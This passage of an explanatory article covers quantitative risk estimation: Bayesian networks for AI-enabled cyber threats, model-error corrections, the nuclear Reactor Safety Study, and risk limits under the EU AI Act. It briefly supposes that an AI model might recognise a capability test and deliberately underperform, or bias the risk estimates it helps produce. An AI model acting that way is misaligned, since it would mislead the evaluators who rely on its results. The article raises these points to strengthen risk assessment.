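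Even estimating what criminals could do without AI is getting harder. As they adopt it, fewer attacks happen without it, and incident databases often don't record whether it was used. Jackson and colleagues think researchers may eventually have to recruit volunteers and compare those who have access to a model with those who don't.

### Updating a Bayesian network

Jackson and colleagues had earlier proposed using Bayesian networks to judge whether an AI-enabled cyber threat has crossed a limit that should trigger a response, such as an audit or a pause in deployment. In these networks, arrows run from causes to effects, and a table gives each effect's probability for every combination of its causes. When new evidence changes the probability of one cause or effect, the network updates the others using Bayes' theorem.

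A small hypothetical network has one effect, a major attack within a year, and two causes: whether an AI model gives attackers substantial help and whether their targets have strong defences.

| Model gives substantial help | Defences | Probability of a major attack |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Weak | 30% |
| Yes | Strong | 5% |
| No | Weak | 5% |
| No | Strong | 1% |

Analysts start with a 20 per cent probability that the model gives substantial help and a 70 per cent probability that defences are strong. The chance of a major attack is then

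- with help: 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.125
- without help: 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.022
- overall: 0.2 × 0.125 + 0.8 × 0.022 = 0.043

A limit of 5 per cent would allow the company to release the model. The company then gives it a set of hacking tasks. A model that could give substantial help would pass 80 per cent of the time, and one that could not would pass 10 per cent of the time. It passes, so the probability that it gives substantial help becomes

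(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.67

The chance of a major attack rises to 0.67 × 0.125 + 0.33 × 0.022, or about 9 per cent, which is over the limit. If the targets could then raise the probability of strong defences from 70 to 95 per cent, the chance of a major attack would fall to 4.6 per cent. The same network can therefore be used to calculate the effects of both the evidence and a possible response.

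If the model had failed the test, the chance of an attack would have fallen from 4.3 to 2.7 per cent. But a capable model might recognise the test and deliberately underperform. If this reduced a capable model's chance of passing to 40 per cent, a failure would lower the risk only to 3.7 per cent. If the model passed a second test, an analyst who treated the two tests as independent would raise the probability of substantial help from 67 to 94 per cent. That estimate would be far too confident if the second test used nearly the same tasks as the first.

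The tables grow quickly with the number of causes. An effect with two yes-or-no causes needs four probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024, most of which an expert would have to guess. A standard network also cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly represent how attackers and defenders respond to each other. Analysts can work around this by making a copy of the network for each month, but every copy adds numbers to estimate.

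Wisakanto and colleagues think Bayesian networks could be useful in their framework because different pathways often share steps. They also see value in requiring assessors to write down their starting probabilities. Two people who disagree about the final risk can then see whether they differ on the model's abilities, the strength of defences, or something else.

### Choosing a model for the decision

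Jackson and colleagues compare the scenario models with the Bayesian networks and treat the PRA for AI framework as a foundation for both. People behind all three approaches worked on the paper, so it is not an outside assessment, but it discusses the approaches' problems frankly.

| | PRA for AI | Scenario models | Bayesian networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Aspects of a system | Attackers, targets and means | Causes that affect a chosen limit |
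| Main inputs | Judgement, tests and other assessments | Incident data, benchmarks and elicitation | Starting beliefs, probability tables and new evidence |
| Result | Risk levels from 0 to 9, with reasons | Distribution of annual harm | Probability of crossing a limit |
| Useful for | Finding neglected harms | Comparing safeguards | Revising a judgement |
| Main weakness | Coarse levels that do not add up | Scenarios left out | Many probabilities without data |

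Murray and colleagues say that the PRA for AI framework, by Wisakanto and colleagues, offers a systematic but "potentially overwhelming" choice of scenarios. They also distinguish their own stage-by-stage probabilities from the framework's formula, which multiplies the chances that a capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that harm follows. But Wisakanto and colleagues present the formula as a simplified example and also ask for a probability at each step, so the two methods differ less in this respect than in how they treat the result. Wisakanto and colleagues assign the result to a risk level, while Murray and colleagues carry it forward as a distribution.

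The workshop's participants largely agreed that analysts will need several models, partly because different decisions need different kinds of estimate. Since nobody can model every scenario, the total risk from the modelled scenarios is best read as a lower bound. Analysts can still use a lower bound to show that backups prevent more damage than an email filter, but not to show that the total risk is below a limit, because the missing scenarios might push it over.

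Comparing several models also shows which conclusions depend on each model's assumptions. If one model predicts $54 million of annual damage and another predicts $500 million, but both rank backups above the filter, a company has some reason to buy the backups first. Their agreement is weaker evidence if both models use the same experts or benchmarks, because an error in those sources would affect both.

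Participants agreed less about how detailed a model should be. A longer chain of events can represent an attack more faithfully, but each added stage needs another estimate. Several participants doubted that the available data justify very detailed models. They also noted that most models describe a single moment, while attackers and defenders change their methods from month to month. Participants generally wanted analysts to revise a model after important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI or the discovery of a new type of attack, and not only on fixed dates. To make this easier, analysts could list the model's assumptions with the evidence for each, and check the list whenever new information arrives.

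### False precision and unstated judgement

A committee that reads a risk estimate of "3.7 per cent" may not realise that the figure comes from four people's opinions about an event that has never happened. Jackson and colleagues warn that more detail can give a false sense of accuracy, and that small changes to poorly supported assumptions can produce very different results. In the network above, for example, raising the starting probability of substantial help from 20 to 30 per cent takes the risk over the 5 per cent limit before anyone has run a test.

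Wisakanto and colleagues reply that decision-makers will judge the risk anyway, and that without explicit estimates they will rely on words such as "plausible" or on unexamined intuitions. Using broad levels avoids claiming more precision than the assessors have, and critics can challenge specific points in the written reasons. Murray and colleagues add that verbal predictions are hard to prove wrong. Almost any later figure will fit a company's prediction that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime, but if the company predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the damage stays the same, its model clearly needs revising.

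This reply is convincing for frequent events such as ransomware attacks, because we can check the prediction against what happens in the next few years. It is weaker for catastrophes. If an expert estimates an annual probability of 1 in 10,000, ten years without a catastrophe would provide almost no evidence about whether the estimate was right. By the calculation for a clean test, those ten years would rule out only annual probabilities above about 26 per cent. Written reasons still help because critics can examine the argument for each step, but critics cannot check the final probability against experience.

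There is little evidence about how accurate experts are on these questions. Workshop participants thought that people who understand both a field such as cybersecurity and the current state of AI would give the best estimates, but such people are scarce. The participants also noted that some generalists with good forecasting records do about as well as specialists on certain tasks. It is unknown whether this holds for a question as technical as how much a language model helps with one stage of a cyberattack. Groups of human experts have also disagreed about cyber risk, so their estimates are an uncertain standard for judging other estimates.

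Murray and colleagues compared language models' answers with those of human experts, then tried using the models as additional estimators. Jackson and colleagues cite work by Quarks and colleagues in which language models' estimates of cyber risk were consistent with each other and changed in sensible directions, but nobody has shown that their absolute values are right. A high correlation with human estimates would not show this, because estimates that are all ten times too high can correlate perfectly with the correct ones. The method is also somewhat circular, since a language model helps estimate the danger from systems like itself. A model that had learned to seek favourable assessments could bias the result, and one trained on the same published opinions as the experts could repeat their mistakes.

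Researchers can test parts of a risk model without waiting for a catastrophe. Suppose experts estimate that an AI model raises a novice's chance of breaking into a practice network from 10 to 30 per cent. A trial could give 100 novices access to the model and ask another 100 to work without it. If 15 novices succeeded with the model and 12 without it, the experts' estimate for that stage would look much too high. Analysts could then replace one guess in the chain with a measurement, though the trial would not measure how many novices want to commit crimes or how well real companies defend themselves. Analysts don't need to test every guess this way. They can change each factor in turn to see how far the final figure moves, and Jackson and colleagues note that an error may matter less in a factor that barely affects the result.

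## How uncertain the final figure is, and what it can decide

The shuttle's event tree gave a collision frequency of 0.0001 a year, or one collision in 10,000 years. Allowing for fog raised it to 0.00076 a year. An operator deciding whether to run the shuttle needs to know how far the true frequency could be from the calculated one, and whether an error that large would change the decision.

### Chance and ignorance

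Even if every number in the tree were right, the number of collisions would still vary by chance. At 0.0001 collisions per shuttle per year, a fleet of 1,000 shuttles would average one collision every ten years. In a given ten years, it would have a 37 per cent chance of none, a 37 per cent chance of one, and a 26 per cent chance of two or more. An operator who sees two collisions in that time therefore can't conclude that the estimate was wrong.

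Analysts also have epistemic uncertainty about the inputs, which more data would reduce. The risk model itself may be wrong, for example because it leaves out an accident sequence or treats two linked failures as independent. Measuring the inputs more precisely would not correct these errors.

Analysts usually handle uncertain inputs with Monte Carlo simulation. Suppose they are 90 per cent confident that the detector's miss probability is within a factor of 3 of 0.001, that the brake's failure probability is within a factor of 3 of 0.01, and that the number of pedestrians is within a factor of 1.5 of 10 a year. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, 90 per cent of the simulated results lie between 0.00002 and 0.0005 collisions a year. The median is 0.0001, but a few high results pull the average up to 0.00016.

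Multiplying the three worst values gives 15 × 0.003 × 0.03 = 0.00135, nearly three times the top of the simulated range. This product is very pessimistic, since all three inputs would be that bad or worse in only about 1 run in 8,000.

The simulation needs a distribution for every input, but an analyst often has only a range. Probability bounds analysis keeps the range and calculates the highest and lowest probability that each result could have. Suppose the analyst knows only that the detector's miss probability lies between 0.00033 and 0.003, but keeps the distributions for the other two inputs. The chance that the collision frequency exceeds 0.0005 a year is then almost zero at the low end of that range and 24 per cent at the high end. The Monte Carlo simulation gave 5 per cent, but it assumed a bell curve for the detector that the analyst may have had no evidence for.

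Bounds also help when nobody knows how strongly two failures depend on each other. If the detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 and the brake fails 1 time in 100, the probability that both fail is between 0 and 0.001. It is 0 if the failures never coincide and 0.001 if the brake fails whenever the detector misses. With 10 pedestrians a year, the collision frequency could be from 0 to 0.01 per year.

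### The chance that the model is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that experts who calculate the probability of a disaster are really giving its probability on the assumption that their argument is sound. The theory behind it may be flawed, the model may not fit the problem, or someone may have made a mistake in the calculation. The full probability has two terms:

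P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster given sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster given flawed)

For the shuttle, suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is wrong, and that in that case the brake fails whenever the detector misses. The probability of a joint failure per encounter is then

0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.0000199

This is about twice the original 0.00001. The correction becomes much larger if engineers add safeguards that reduce the calculated figure but leave the second term alone:

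| Calculated probability per encounter | With a 1% chance of a wrong model | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.0000199 | 2 times |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000110 | 11 times |
| 0.0000001 | 0.0000101 | 101 times |

In the last row, almost all the risk comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. The operator would gain more by checking the model, or by limiting the shuttle's speed in case it is wrong, than by adding another safeguard of the same kind.

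Ord and his co-authors applied the argument to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist had spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Suppose there were a one in a million chance of a flaw in the safety argument, and a one in a million chance of disaster if it were flawed. The chance of both would be 10⁻¹², which is 10²⁸ times as large as 10⁻⁴⁰. The physicist's figure would therefore add almost nothing to the total probability of disaster, though this is not evidence that the accelerator was dangerous.

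The two new numbers are guesses. If the chance of a wrong model is 0.1 per cent, the shuttle's figure is 0.000011, and if it is 10 per cent, the figure is 0.00011. A wrong model can also overstate the danger. The formula therefore can't reliably correct the figure, but it gives a good reason to distrust any calculated probability far below the chance that the analyst has made a mistake. Nuclear power has the longest record of how such calculations have turned out.

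### The Reactor Safety Study

The Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated American nuclear power, began the *Reactor Safety Study* in 1972. Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed the study, which involved 60 people over three years. The study, published by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, estimated the frequency of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 per year for 100 reactors. Reactors of this type had run commercially for only about 200 reactor-years, without a melt. By the 3/n rule for a test with no failures, that record could exclude only frequencies above 0.015 per year, 300 times the estimate. The rest of the support for the estimate had to come from the event trees and fault trees.

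Rasmussen's team gave its probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of 5 in either direction. The team admitted that it could not prove it had considered every accident sequence, but thought a missing one was unlikely to change the total much. The executive summary estimated that 100 reactors had a one in a million chance each year of an accident killing 1,000 or more people, the same as the chance of a meteor striking an American population centre and killing that many. This comparison counted only deaths soon after the accident. Elsewhere, the summary estimated that a reactor accident with a one in a million chance could also cause about 170 cancers a year, mostly over a few decades.

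After strong criticism, the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty. The team had too little data for many components, could not quantify common cause failures properly, and used some incorrect statistical methods. Other errors pushed the estimated probabilities up, because the calculation gave operators no credit for improvising during an accident, as the crew at the Browns Ferry plant had done, and used cautious regulatory assumptions throughout.

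Lewis and colleagues still judged the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. But one of the group's seven members, Frank von Hippel, doubted that it could ever show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone could prove. The group advised against using the method to estimate absolute failure probabilities for subsystems unless analysts had adequate data and could quantify the uncertainty. Without adequate data, analysts could still map the accident sequences and calculate bounds.

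The industry's response was more favourable to the numbers. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the average accident probability was most likely 12 times too high. But it agreed with Lewis on the main point, finding the error bars too small by a factor of 13. Lewis said on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that he thought Rasmussen agreed too.

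The NRC accepted the criticism and disavowed the executive summary. Its historian, Thomas Wellock, writes in the agency's short history of the episode, *The Reactor Safety Study*, that PRA was then dead for two months. In March 1979, an accident at Three Mile Island destroyed a reactor. A small loss of coolant and operator error both played a part. Rasmussen's team had identified both as major contributors to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained six months before the accident that the NRC was not giving these risks enough attention. The commissions that investigated the accident called for more risk assessment, and by 1982 the NRC's chairman considered it important for licensing and for setting research priorities.

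The accident is weaker evidence about the figure of 1 in 20,000. American plants had accumulated roughly 400 reactor-years by then, so the estimate implied about a 2 per cent chance of a core melt over that time. At the top of the stated uncertainty range, the chance was about 10 per cent.

### The accident record

By 2012 the world's reactors had run for 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core damage events in that time, depending on whether the three damaged reactors at Fukushima count as one event or three. A cautious estimate for common reactor designs is one event per 10,000 reactor-years, which would have meant about one event over the same period.

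If the estimates were right, three or more events would occur by chance 8 to 19 per cent of the time. Five or more would occur less than 2 per cent of the time, but that calculation treats the three Fukushima reactors as independent, when one tsunami disabled them all. The record therefore suggests, but does not prove, that the estimates were too low. It fits the 1975 estimate of 1 in 20,000 less well, since three or more events would then occur only 1 to 4 per cent of the time. However, Rasmussen's team had studied American water-cooled reactors, and the Chernobyl reactor had a very different design.

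*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear accidents, reports that earlier studies had almost universally found that PRA dramatically underestimates risk. Those studies pool reactors of different ages, designs and countries, so their results don't show which plant's assessment is wrong, but they give an outsider a reason to add an allowance for model error. For example, Fukushima's operator had calculated a core damage frequency of one in a million a year. If an assessor had allowed a 1 per cent chance that the model left out an event with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 a year, the total would have been about 11 in a million a year.

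### Replacing a calculated zero

Analysts sometimes make such an allowance by judgement. Galushin, Trundle and colleagues (2026) studied emergency cooling for a small reactor, the BWRX-300, in *An Approach to Assessment of Reliability of Passive Safety Systems*. The cooling system needs no pumps. Steam rises into heat exchangers in a pool of water, condenses, and drains back into the reactor. To find out how often this natural circulation might fail, they simulated an accident 93 times with varied inputs and recorded the highest temperature of the metal around the fuel.

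The results averaged 569.4 kelvin with a standard deviation of 0.05. The limit was about 1,477 kelvin, some 18,000 standard deviations away, and every statistical method Galushin and colleagues tried gave a failure probability of effectively zero. They considered zero inappropriate because natural circulation is complicated and they had varied only some of the relevant inputs, so they chose 1 in 10 million instead. This was close to the probability of a ruptured valve, the least likely component failure in their assessment, and to another team's result for a different reactor.

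They also checked how much their choice of value mattered. Raising it a hundredfold, to 1 in 100,000, increased the core damage frequency by only 0.6 per cent. However, the model treats failures of natural circulation in the system's three cooling loops as independent. If one cause could stop the circulation in all three with a probability of 1 in 100,000, the probability of losing the whole system would rise about 40-fold, from 0.000000254 to about 0.00001. An analyst who varies a doubtful number should therefore vary the assumption of independence with it.

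A calculated zero for the shuttle's detector would be harder to replace, because engineers know how rarely the best valves rupture but have no comparable figure for the best detectors on the shuttle's route.

### Ranking safeguards and meeting a limit

A rough estimate can be good enough to choose between two safeguards. Suppose the shuttle's operator can buy either a better detector, which misses half as many pedestrians, or a second radar brake. Even in the fog example, where the second brake makes collisions only about ten times rarer, it clearly reduces collisions more than the better detector does. Uncertainty about the number of pedestrians doesn't change this comparison because it affects both options equally.

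Showing that the shuttle meets a limit is harder. Suppose the law allows 0.0002 collisions a year. The calculated frequency of 0.0001 is half of that, but the frequency exceeds the limit in 24 per cent of the Monte Carlo samples. Fog raises the frequency to almost four times the limit. To prove compliance, the operator would have to bound every important contribution to the frequency, including the chance that the model is wrong.

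Model error can also change which safety improvement ranks first. Suppose again that the model has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, every radar brake fails when the detector misses. The better detector then reduces the probability of a joint failure from 0.0000199 to 0.00000995, and the second brake reduces it to 0.0000101. The second brake loses its large advantage because it doesn't help in the 1 per cent of cases that now account for half the risk.

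### Per interaction or per year

Whoever sets a limit also has to state what it counts. The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) points out that this probability could be the chance of harm in one interaction with a system or the chance of any harm during a year.

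Suppose a program that screens job applications discriminates unlawfully in 1 case in 100,000, and a regulator sets a limit of 1 in 1,000:

| Event | Probability | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| A given application leads to discrimination | 0.001% | Yes |
| An employer with 500 applications a year discriminates at least once | 0.5% | No |
| At least one case in a million applications a year | 99.995% | No |

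All three rows describe the same program. An applicant may care most about the first row, while a regulator responsible for all applicants should expect about ten cases a year. Rasmussen's team had a similar choice of figures and reported both that an individual's chance of dying soon after a reactor accident was 1 in 5 billion a year and that 100 reactors had a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt.

The choice of interpretation matters because companies will do much of the assessment themselves. The Act lets providers argue that a system in a sensitive field poses no significant risk and so avoid the high-risk category. Once the high-risk rules apply, providers must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, but Gasiola and colleagues found no official method for calculating it. They warn of "risk hacking", in which a company picks whichever interpretation gives the lowest figure. A company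 could also collect very little data, observe no harm, and report a probability of zero. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations.

They also think the Act fits a "severity-first" approach. A regulator would first ask how bad a system's harms could be, then estimate probabilities only for systems whose harms could be serious. This avoids multiplying probability by severity, which can make an extreme harm look minor if its estimated probability is low enough. The regulator still has to rank the severity of harms such as lost privacy and unfair trials, which have no common unit.

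### Rules for accepting a risk

Under the rule "as low as reasonably practicable" in British safety law, an operator must keep reducing a risk until the cost of the next improvement would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a second radar brake costs $2,000 and lasts ten years. On the original estimate, it prevents about 0.001 collisions over its life, or $2 million per collision prevented. With fog included, it prevents about 0.007, or about $290,000 each. If a collision does $1 million of harm, the operator clearly has to buy the brake under the second estimate but could dispute that under the first. Applying the rule therefore takes more than a ranking, though an estimate within a factor of two or three would often be enough.

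Another rule is that a new system must be at least as safe as what it replaces. Suppose human drivers on the same route would hit a pedestrian once in 2,000 years, or 0.0005 times a year. That is the top of the shuttle's simulated range, so the operator could claim 95 per cent confidence that the shuttle is at least as safe. With fog included, the figure is 0.00076 and the shuttle would fail. Under this rule, regulators don't have to decide how many collisions are tolerable, and they can use measured data, as Waymo's comparison with human drivers does. But the rule usually compares rates, so it can miss a rise in total collisions. If driverless shuttles were half as dangerous but so cheap that a city ran five times as many, there would be two and a half times as many collisions. General-purpose models also do many jobs that no single earlier system did, so it's often unclear what to compare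 them with.

### Numerical limits for general-purpose AI

Companies that provide general-purpose models can sign the EU's Code of Practice as one way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. According to Jackson and colleagues, the code requires providers of the most advanced models to carry out both systemic risk modelling (describing how a model could lead to large-scale harm) and systemic risk estimation (estimating how likely and how severe that harm would be). The code requires "state of the art" methods but doesn't define them, and researchers haven't agreed on what they are. Two companies could therefore both follow the code and produce results that can't be compared.

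Touzet and colleagues suggest a stricter arrangement in which developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. They leave the choice of limits to policymakers.

Developers have mostly not chosen them either. Twelve companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these frameworks on 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk the company would tolerate. Many said that risks must not be "severe" or must be "acceptable", without saying how to measure this. Most also scored near zero on plans to look for risks not yet identified.

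A framework may still set a limit on a model's abilities, such as how much it helps a hacker. To turn this into a risk limit, a company would have to state the risk it will accept, such as "less than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of more than $1 billion of damage", and show that its safeguards keep the risk below that. Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks as they stood in 2025. Companies have revised some of them since, so the scores may not apply to the versions in force in late 2026. The reviewers work at SaferAI, which developed the standard they used, and they acknowledge that scoring involves judgement.

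California can fine large developers up to $1 million for breaking their own frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation remains unclear. A court could check compliance with a numerical limit far more easily than with a promise to keep risks acceptable.

### When an update voids the estimate

Even a well-supported estimate expires when the system or its surroundings change. Most American nuclear plants update their PRAs about every three years, according to the National Research Council, and the NRC requires a current one when an operator uses it to justify a change to its licence. The developer of a learned component may retrain it every few months. How much of the old assessment survives depends on the change:

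| Change to the shuttle | What still holds | What the analyst must redo |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained detector | Brake tests, pedestrian counts | Miss rate, and how often both safeguards fail together |
| New camera | Brake tests, pedestrian counts | Miss rate, and how often both safeguards fail together |
| New route | Results for each kind of condition, if the conditions are truly alike | Mix of conditions, pedestrian counts |
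| Higher speed | Pedestrian counts | Tests of both safeguards, which now have less time |
| More shuttles on the same route | Safeguard tests | Pedestrian counts per shuttle, total for the fleet |

A company that uses someone else's language model may not know when the model has changed. It therefore needs a contract that requires the provider to announce updates, or a way to keep using the version it tested.

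After retraining, the old miss rate is still some evidence about the new detector. Suppose engineers are 99 per cent sure that the new version misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, as before, but see a 1 per cent chance that retraining has damaged it so badly that it misses 1 in 10. The expected miss rate is

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00199

This is twice the old rate. Fifty encounters without a failure would nearly remove the difference, because a detector that bad would have only a 0.5 per cent chance of completing them all without failing. A short test after every update can therefore detect a large loss of reliability.

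Small increases in the miss rate take much longer to detect. The operator would need about 16,000 encounters, or 16 years of driving for a fleet of 100 shuttles, to tell a miss rate of 0.002 from 0.001 with a 5 per cent chance of error either way. Replaying recorded encounters to both versions would be much faster, but it would reveal the increase only if the recordings include the situations that the new version has started to get wrong.
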